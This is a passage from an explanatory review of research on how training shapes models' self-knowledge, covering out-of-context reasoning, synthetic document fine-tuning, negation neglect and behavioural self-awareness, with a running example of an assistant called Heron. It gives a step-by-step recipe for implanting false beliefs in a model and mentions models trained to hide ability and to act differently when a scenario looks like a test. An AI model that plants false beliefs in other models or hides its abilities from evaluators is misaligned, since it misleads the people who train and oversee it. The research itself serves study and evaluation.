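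A model must link the name in an article to itself before it can apply what the article says. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. In Willison's test, a Claude model without its system prompt gave its name but not its version. An article about the limits of one version might therefore have no effect on that version, or might affect a later version that doesn't have those limits.

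### Recognising the chatbot from its replies

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the link in the other direction, from behaviour to name. Abduction means inferring the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on questions and answers describing three chatbots: Pangolin; a version of Albatross that answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies fitted one of the chatbots, and asked the model for its name and how it behaves.

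After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It didn't reliably identify itself as Albatross or Axolotl, and GPT-4o mini didn't identify itself as any of the three chatbots. The result is hard to generalise from because it appeared for only one chatbot in one model.

GPT-4o also called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when the conversation contained no earlier replies. The untrained versions never used the invented names, so training on descriptions of chatbots was enough to change the model's output about its identity. The training texts had the same question-and-answer format as the test, which may have made the change easier to produce than it would be with news articles. Still, a developer who trains a model on descriptions of other AI systems should check whether the model applies them to itself.

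Descriptions can also make a behaviour easier to train later. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words that began with vowels. The model that had learned the descriptions took four rounds to reach an average of 50% vowel-initial words, compared with seven for the model that hadn't. The model with the descriptions called itself Axolotl more often in the early rounds, but by the sixth it did so less often than before the first, so it's unclear how much recognising the character contributed.

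Berglund and colleagues had found a much larger effect with a small LLaMA model. They asked it in English for film reviews and gave it a reward after each one:

reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

A model that had learned the description of Pangolin was writing 88% of its reviews in German after 500 training steps. A model trained on the same texts without Pangolin never discovered the bonus. The first model then tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. So an article about Heron's poor French might have no visible effect at first but later change how quickly further training makes the model decline letters in French.

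### What training might change inside the network

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the change inside the network that produces such effects. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks. In one, the training texts gave distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities, and the model had to work out which city this was. In another, it had to identify a mathematical function from its inputs and outputs, and in a third it learned to prefer cautious choices.

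The researchers trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers that modifies the output of a layer while the original network stays fixed. An adapter can in principle change the model's internal state differently for every token. In these tasks, it mostly did something close to

new state = old state + c × v

where v is a fixed direction and c is a number that sets the size of the push. For each task, the researchers compared the changes at 40 tokens, half of them from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that nearly all of them lay along the same line. Training v directly, without an adapter, worked as well or better on these three tasks.

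In the cautious model, the words most closely associated with the direction included "cautious", "clarinet" and words for "reduce" in several languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents a general concept such as caution, and that training pushes it towards that concept. Everything else that depends on the concept would then change too, which would explain why a model can apply what it learned to questions unlike those in its training. For the city and function tasks, they added the directly trained vector only at the code name, so a single direction can apparently attach a fact to a name.

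Their models learned from examples rather than written descriptions, so the same explanation may not hold for Pangolin. If it does, the articles about Heron could push the model towards a broader trait than the one they describe, such as being bad at foreign languages. A developer who trains in a limit on French should therefore also test Spanish and German.

### Writing documents that make a claim take hold

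*Synthetic document fine-tuning* applies the lesson about paraphrases on a larger scale. A developer fine-tunes a model on generated articles, posts and reports that treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

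1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
2. Have a model list types of document that might mention the claim, think of specific documents of each type, write them, and revise each one once.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a short tag in front of each generated document. Without the web pages and tags, the model brings up the claim in unrelated conversations.
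4. Fine-tune the model to predict the text, leaving out the tags.

Teaching a model one claim takes about 20 million tokens of documents, which average about 500 tokens each. Generating them cost about $80 with the model the researchers mostly used.

Slocum and colleagues tested what makes the documents effective by improving a deliberately poor set. The original documents contradicted the description of the invented world, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of being artificial, such as "[Name Here]". Making them consistent or more direct greatly increased how often the model answered in line with the claim, while making them more realistic helped much less.

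The apparent authority of the source hardly mattered either. The results were about the same whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. A source's track record may still influence a model, however. Berglund and colleagues attributed descriptions of chatbots to two invented news sources. The training texts also revealed the real tasks of some of the chatbots, which gave the model evidence of which source was usually right. When one source was right about 75% of these chatbots, the model followed it for 92% of the others.

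Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the results when the model had to use the claim indirectly, such as when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. For a limit on French, the equivalent indirect test is to give the model the letter itself. A developer who only asks "Can Heron read French?" could therefore conclude that a repetitive set of documents had worked when it had changed little besides the answer to that question.

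The effect usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though implausible claims needed more. The probability the model assigned to a claim before training explained nearly 60% of the variation in outcomes between claims on most tests. Even when training succeeded, the model didn't always treat the claim as true. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

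It is hard to predict where "Heron cannot read French" would fall on this scale. The model may have little stored information that contradicts the sentence, which would make it easy to implant, but every French text the model processes well is evidence against it. Slocum and colleagues implanted facts rather than limits on skill. A model can change what it outputs about cake temperatures without losing any ability, so their success doesn't show that similar articles would make a model worse at French.

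### Documents that label a claim as false

People also write about claims they reject. An article might repeat a rumour that Heron can browse the web, then say that the rumour is false. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn from such texts in *Negation Neglect*. They made up six claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that treated each claim as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document, warning that its content was false and that nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, on the documents for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions about its claim.

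| Training documents | Answers in line with the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4% |
| Same, with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Same, with the true facts as well | 39.9% |
| Negation inside the sentence (two claims only) | 0% and 7% |

The warnings had almost no effect, even when the researchers put one before and one after every sentence that mentioned the claim. In what they call *negation neglect*, a model trained on texts that mark a claim as false comes to treat the claim as true. The model could understand the warnings, since only 15.3% of its answers agreed with the claim when the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead of training on them.

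Other labels failed in the same way. After training on documents that called a claim fictional or gave it a 3% chance of being true, a smaller Qwen model agreed with the claim more than 97% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

A negation inside the sentence, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", mostly worked. The 7% in the table comes from the claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, is a dentist. After training on documents that denied this, the model also denied it in open questions but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. The figure fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, so repeating those words probably caused the association. These documents were newly written to describe the claim as a myth, so they differed from the others in more than the position of the word "not".

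Mayne and colleagues think training favours solutions in which the model treats the claim as true. To test this, they trained a model on documents that repeatedly warned about the false claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, along with 150 questions whose answers didn't support the claim. The model learned to deny the claim and predicted the documents just as well as a model trained without those questions, so denying the claim was compatible with learning the documents. But when they removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model soon began to treat the claim as true again. They don't know where this tendency comes from.

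Models know that Harry Potter isn't real, but they may not have learned this from labels. Their initial training includes many texts that discuss the books as books, not just the story with a warning attached, and it is far more varied than fine-tuning on a single claim. Mayne and colleagues trained small adapters rather than the whole network, and haven't shown that the effect occurs in initial training.

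In an informal forum follow-up, an experimenter reported that models believed a claim much less when it was attributed to a known fiction author or denied by a credible expert. A reader pointed out that testing one claim can't show whether the model had learned to pay attention to the label or just to reject that claim. The experimenter agreed that differences in wording largely explained the result, so it isn't good evidence that naming an author works where a plain "this is fiction" failed.

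The safest way to state a model's limits is probably to put the negation inside the sentence, as in "Heron cannot browse the web". Writing "Heron can browse the web" and then warning that this is false could teach the model that it can browse. This inference is based on claims about athletes, volcanoes and an invented man, and it may not hold for claims about the model itself.

In an experiment closer to the model's own conduct, the researchers trained models on chats in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning such as "The model should not produce responses like this." Qwen3-30B adopted the bad behaviour about as often as when the chats had no warning, although not all the other models did. Chats in which an assistant wrongly says it can't read French may therefore be poor training material, even if every chat is labelled as a mistake. Chats that show the correct answer avoid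 this problem.

Mayne and colleagues also describe a short unpublished experiment in which the model did not learn the claim. They put a paragraph stating the claim in the user's message and trained the model only on the document that followed. Presumably, the model could use the paragraph to predict the document, so storing the claim in the network would have improved its predictions less.

### The same fact in a prompt and in training

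Slocum and colleagues compared giving a model a false claim in a system prompt with training it on documents that present the claim as true. For each claim, they had a model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. Prompted models used the claims in practical tasks and indirect estimates about as readily as trained models did. The researchers also challenged the models in two ways. In one test, they told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the trained models usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge.

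Adding the system prompt to a trained model didn't reliably strengthen the effect, and for the least plausible claims it weakened the effect considerably. If a developer has already trained a fact into a model, repeating it in the prompt may not help.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make facts in a prompt affect a model the same way as facts from training. They generated documents about thousands of false facts, put the relevant fact in a tagged section of the prompt before each document, and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict the document. They then put a new false fact in the same section and asked the model questions that depended on it. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source in its answer or written reasoning.

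| Facts in training | Belief in new facts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

Between the last two rows, belief rose by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in the number of facts. Adding more documents about the same facts helped less. With only 40 facts, training on 100 documents per fact raised belief from 0.08 to 0.28, while training on 500 per fact raised it only to 0.32.

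Despite its low score, the original model sometimes used the fact in the prompt. In the 40-fact test, it acted on the new fact in 30% of answers, but in only 8% did it do so without mentioning where the fact came from. In the main tests, when it went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. The trained model instead presented the fact as its own knowledge. Given a prompt stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, it wrote in its reasoning, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995", and calculated the company's age from that date.

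These answers were still less stable than those from ordinary document training. When a user objected twice and claimed that reliable sources disagreed, the model gave up the fact more often than models trained on that one fact. It also cited the prompt more often for events after its training data ended, perhaps because it had no memory of them. Adding rewards for never mentioning the prompt raised the scores, but the researchers warn that this might teach the model to hide its source without changing anything else.

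Model size may also matter. After similar training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the new facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. A stronger model may therefore not accept a stated fact as its own, even if a smaller one did.

Sutradhar and Roger also estimated which words the models' internal states would favour. When the original model processed text based on a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up far more than when the prompt contained no fact. This didn't happen in the trained model. Slocum and colleagues had found that prompted claims looked like true ones on a simple test of the network's internal states. They used a larger model and the most persuasive of 20 prompts, whereas Sutradhar and Roger usually supplied a single bare sentence, so the difference in prompts may explain the different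 results. A stricter test by Slocum and colleagues could distinguish most implanted claims from real knowledge, but not the most plausible claims the model had learned from documents.

Training on documents also has a drawback that a prompt doesn't. Models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. The model trained on many facts with their prompts kept most of this ability, and its scores on three general tests barely changed.

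These facts are all about the world, but Sutradhar and Roger also tried some about the model's own situation, to see whether they could change how it behaved when a scenario looked like a test. The tagged section didn't clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt, partly because small models often already acted as if such statements were true. The researchers don't claim that the model believed these facts, because it might just have been going along with the prompt. Its behaviour alone can't show which was the case, as with the refusals in the four-prompt test.

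A model that cites its prompt has failed by the study's measure, but a help desk may want this behavior because it shows customers where a limit comes from. If the developer instead trains the model on the same sentence, the customer is more likely to read "I can't read French", with no sign that the developer put it there.

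## What a model learns about itself from examples

Training data can show how a model behaves without describing that behavior. Instead of writing articles about Heron's limits, a developer could train it on thousands of conversations in which it forwards French letters to a translation desk, without stating in any of them that it always does this. Heron would probably learn to forward the letters, but it might not be able to tell a customer about the limit. Experiments testing this ability in similar cases have produced nearly opposite results.

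### Risky choices with no mention of risk

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few hundred choices between two options, such as a guaranteed $50 or a 50% chance of $100. In one version of the data, the answer was always the riskier option, and in the other it was always the safer one. Each answer was a single letter, A or B, and the researchers filtered words such as "risk" and "safe" out of the questions.

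The researchers then asked the models to describe their attitude to risk in one word. After the risky training, 97% of the answers were "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless". After the cautious training, every answer was "cautious". GPT-4o without this training most often answered "balanced" or "cautious". They call this *behavioural self-awareness*, a model's ability to describe its learned behaviour without examples of that behaviour in the prompt.

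As few as 32 examples were enough. The next table compares how likely the models were to choose the riskier of two lotteries with how they rated their own appetite for risk from 0 to 100. Each trained model saw its examples once.

| Training | Chance of choosing the riskier lottery | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 2.9 |
| 32 risky choices | 98% | 57.4 |
| 128 risky choices | 95% | 21.5 |
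| 32 cautious choices | 10% | 2.0 |
| 128 cautious choices | 12% | 2.6 |

The models' self-ratings are a poor measure of their behaviour. The untrained model chose the riskier lottery about half the time but rated itself as almost completely risk-averse. Training it to be cautious changed its choices a great deal but barely changed its rating, because the rating was already close to zero. The two risk-seeking models behaved almost identically but gave very different ratings. Among models trained on the same data with different settings, self-ratings did correlate with behaviour, at 0.45 in one group and 0.67 in the other, but the interval for the lower figure runs from 0.03 to 0.74.

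The training also changed how the models described other people. A model trained to make risky choices tended to describe "my friend Lucy" as risk-seeking too. Training may therefore have made risk more prominent in all of the model's answers, which would produce a correct self-description without any self-knowledge. However, when Betley and colleagues added examples in which other named people made ordinary choices, the models still described themselves as risk-seeking but almost stopped describing other people that way, even people who weren't in the new examples. A model can therefore learn from contrasting examples to apply a description specifically to itself.

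### Five ingredients that a model avoids but rarely lists

The recipe experiment in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, discussed earlier because compliance and reporting differed, had a different result. Its author, Arin Agarwal, trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. In the first, he had the model write recipes for 900 dishes, replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter, and fine-tuned the model on the results. In the second, he rewarded the model according to how many of the five ingredients it left out. Neither method included a statement that any ingredient was banned.

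He tested the models on 100 other dishes. The trained figures are averages over three runs.

| Test | Before training | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses none of the five in its own list of ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Names at least one of the five as something a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Number of the five it lists as avoided | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
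| Names at least one when told it was trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |

Agarwal had expected reward training to preserve more of the model's ability to report the ban than training on edited recipes, because the model would have to infer what earned the reward, but it preserved less. He suggests this happened because the edited recipes still contained a lot of ordinary cooking knowledge, while the reward depended almost entirely on the absence of five ingredients.

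The untrained model had no ban to report. Its 0.48 in the third row shows how readily it named these common ingredients when asked what it would avoid, and its 65% in the last row consists of guesses prompted by a false statement about its training. After training, the model was less likely to name the ingredients, even though naming them was now correct. This was not a loss of knowledge, because the model had no constraint to know about before training.

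The realistic maximum for the third row is also below 5. The prompt asks which ingredients a traditional chef would use *in this dish* that the model would avoid, and few dishes traditionally contain all five banned ingredients. A fairer score would divide the number of correct answers by the number of banned ingredients in the traditional recipe. The trained models would probably still do badly, since many of their lists must have included none of the five.

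Agarwal also added 20 self-descriptions to the 900 recipes. Each self-description answered a question about the model's habits by naming all five ingredients. The model still listed only 0.16 of them as avoided. But when the model was told about the training, the share of its answers that named at least one ingredient rose from 19% to 43%, so the examples may have helped when the question was more direct. Compliance fell from 90% to 78%. This was a single run in which self-descriptions made up about 2% of the data, so it doesn't show how many would be enough.

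### Why predicting a choice is easier than listing a limit

Another test in the same paper compared a recipe the model wrote with what it said it would personally use in the dish. Its answers correctly predicted whether the recipe included each of the five ingredients 87.8% of the time. Always guessing the most common outcome for each ingredient, regardless of the dish, would have been correct 77.4% of the time.

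This result may not describe a model that had learned the ban. The recipes in this test left out garlic only 19% of the time, so at most 19% of them avoided all five ingredients. The model that avoided all five in about 90% of cases can't have written them. The paper doesn't identify the model used, and the untrained one would fit these figures better. The 87.8% figure therefore can't establish that a trained model predicts its own compliance while failing to list its constraints.

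Even so, there are good reasons to expect the two abilities to differ. To predict which ingredients it will use, the model only has to go from a dish to its usual ingredients, as it does when it writes a recipe. The researcher then notices that garlic is missing. To list what it avoids, the model has to identify what is missing itself and output words that training has made less likely. Similarly, a person's shopping list may predict very well what they buy next, but they may not think of liver if you ask which common foods they never buy.

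Another model should attempt the same predictions, as in Blandfort and Pawar's study, because a model with similar cooking habits might do just as well.

A model trained never to output a word can sometimes still identify it. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to play a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word, such as "bark", without saying it first. The word never appeared in the training conversations, yet the trained models could pick it out of a list of 100 words more than 90% of the time. Those conversations repeatedly included clues to the word, through related subjects such as trees, while a recipe without garlic contains few clues that garlic is the missing ingredient. The models also only had to recognise the word in a list, whereas Agarwal's models had to produce the answer themselves.

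Agarwal's experiment shows that a model can follow a limit without being able to state it. The experiment used one small model, five ingredients and one wording per test, so it can't show how common this is. It also provides little evidence about the safety rules of commercial assistants, because those assistants may be trained on statements of the rules as well as examples of them.

### Reactions that express a belief about ability

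Wu and colleagues, whose questionnaire on beliefs about oneself came up earlier, trained models on reactions to everyday events, which are less direct than choices or recipes. They based the reactions on *core beliefs*, a term from cognitive behavioural therapy for basic beliefs about oneself that shape many reactions. GPT-4o wrote 343 short first-person reactions to events such as a late bus, from the perspective of someone who believes they are incapable. It wrote matching sets for five other beliefs, including being capable. At most 1.2% of the reactions in any set contained a word that named the belief.

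The researchers then gave the trained models 817 multiple-choice factual questions, with "I don't know" as an extra option, and measured the probability each model assigned to that option. The table covers only questions that both versions of a model answered correctly when that option wasn't available.

| Model | "I don't know", trained as incapable | "I don't know", trained as capable |
|---|---|---|
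| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% |

Without the extra option, the two versions of each model differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. The training had therefore created a difference in expressed performance with almost no difference in capability. The models also weren't just repeating a phrase from their training data, because "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions. It appeared in 5 of the "worthless" reactions, which had a smaller effect.

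Some of the difference may come from negativity in general. In Gemma, training on "worthless" rather than "worthy" reactions raised the probability of "I don't know" by 7.4 points across all the questions, compared with 11.9 for "incapable" rather than "capable". The comparison has no neutral version, so part of the gap could come from the "capable" training lowering that probability. The researchers scored fixed answers rather than text the models wrote, so a chatbot might not show the same difference in conversation.

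The result is still a useful warning for someone writing a character. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a shy pupil's reactions, intending to change only its voice, could find that it also declines questions the developer wanted it to answer.

### How much of the effect a prompt reproduces

Wu and colleagues also gave untrained models the same beliefs in a prompt. One prompt stated the belief in a single sentence. Another used 58 to 84 words to describe a persona with the belief, and a third added 16 of the training examples to that description. The figures below cover all the questions of fact. Each is the probability the "incapable" version gave to "I don't know" minus the probability the "capable" version gave it, in percentage points. The brackets show this difference as a share of the training effect.

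| Model | Training | One sentence | Persona | Persona and 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 2.6 (38%) | 2.5 (37%) | 4.4 (65%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 2.2 (14%) | 0.7 (4%) | 2.2 (14%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 7.0 (59%) | 13.4 (113%) | 10.3 (87%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 8.5 (177%) | 8.3 (173%) | 4.4 (92%) |

No prompt was best in every model. In Qwen3-8B, every prompt had a much smaller effect than training, while in Qwen3.5-9B the single sentence had a larger effect than training. Adding examples to the persona strengthened the effect in two models and weakened it in the other two.

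The single sentence did much better on a test of whether the models would give up on hard problems. The "incapable" and "capable" versions differed by 21 to 34 points, compared with 10 to 21 points for training. The sentence also had a larger effect than the persona with examples in all four models. On a test of whether the models would stop trying after being told an answer was wrong, the sentence reproduced 28% of the training effect in Qwen3-8B and between 82% and 116% in the others.

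An explicit statement in a prompt can therefore match or exceed the effect of training on hundreds of examples that only imply the belief, at least on some tasks. But the two conditions differ both in whether the belief is stated or implied and in whether it comes from a prompt or from training. Separating these effects would also require training a model on the statement and putting the examples in a prompt without the persona description. That description names some of the habits that go with the belief, so the persona prompts were partly explicit too.

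These tests mostly measure willingness to answer or keep trying, so they don't show that calling a model incapable makes it less skilled. They also lack a neutral prompt.

### What might explain the different results

One difference is how broad the trait is. An attitude to risk affects many decisions, and ordinary language has many words for it. If training on cautious choices makes a model more cautious in general, as Wang and colleagues suggested, its self-description should change too. Training a model away from garlic in a similar way would make it less likely to use the word both in a recipe and in a list of things it avoids. Betley and colleagues found a weaker effect when they trained models to prefer whichever option contained more apples, even though the models went through those examples ten times instead of three.

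Models' self-reports have also reflected broad traits in other studies. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on data that made them harmful in many ways, then on data that reversed the change (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*). The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage than before it or after the second.

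Breadth can't be the whole explanation, though. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Plunkett and colleagues in which GPT-4o learned to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, and could then report those weights accurately. The weights are very specific facts, but a question about a particular attribute at least identifies what the model should report.

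The wording of the question may matter more. "Do you prefer risk or safety?" names the trait and offers two answers, whereas "What do you avoid?" requires the model to identify the trait itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models with many different trained habits open questions about unusual behaviour. Fewer than 10% of the answers described the right habit, whether the model had 0.6 billion parameters or 14 billion.

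They then trained an adapter to make models report such habits. On habits left out of its training, the adapter raised the rate to 37.7% in the smallest model and 77.3% in the largest. Even a very small adapter helped, so they think the information was already in the models and the adapter only made them report it. But the adapter also made models report habits they didn't have. When the researchers applied an adapter to two models trained to hide some of their ability, 33.0% of the answers described hidden ability, but so did 15.8% of the answers from comparable models without that training.

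Size therefore seems to help more once a model has learned to report its habits. A small model can also answer correctly when the question is easy enough. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to take risks, and all of its answers about its attitude to risk were correct. A 27-billion-parameter model trained to play the secret-word game answered correctly about its goal only 56% to 72% of the time. Size alone is unlikely to explain why Agarwal's model listed so few ingredients, because it is almost as large as the model that described its attitude to risk correctly.

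The direct test would be to ask Agarwal's trained models "Do you avoid garlic?" and repeat the question for each other banned ingredient and for several they use freely. If they answer correctly, their difficulty is in listing the ingredients without a cue. If they give the same answer for garlic as for onions, an ingredient they use, they can't report this limit even with a cue.

### What to check after training a limit

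Suppose the developer has trained Heron to forward French letters and wants to know what else changed. The developer should run the same tests before and after training, because even without this training, the model will sometimes guess a limit correctly.

| Question | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Does it obey? | French letters in formats that weren't in the training data | Heron translates some of them |
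| Is the limit too broad? | Letters in Spanish and German | Heron forwards those too |
| Can it confirm the limit? | "Do you handle letters in French?" and the same question about Spanish | Both answers are the same |
| Can it state the limit unprompted? | "Which letters do you pass on to someone else?" | The answer omits French |
| Has it lost knowledge? | Questions about French vocabulary and about how a translator would render a sentence | More wrong answers than before training |

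A wrong answer in the last row can mean that Heron has lost the knowledge or has only stopped using it. Agarwal's test can't distinguish the two cases, because it counts a chef's ingredients as forgotten whenever the model doesn't name them. Multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, like those Wu and colleagues used, are a better check.

If Heron follows the limit but can't state it, the simplest fix is to put the limit in the system prompt: "You forward letters in French to the translation desk." Adding self-descriptions to the training data might also work, but the recipe experiment suggests that a few won't be enough and may make Heron follow the limit less reliably.

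If Heron also starts to say that human translators don't handle French, the developer can add examples in which other people handle it. The same approach worked for attitudes to risk. Agarwal tried something similar by rewarding the model for leaving the five ingredients out of its own dishes and for including them when it described a chef's. The two goals conflicted throughout training, and in the end the model complied only 3% of the time. Nobody appears to have tried ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds of example for a limit like this, so the developer would have to run the obedience test again afterwards.
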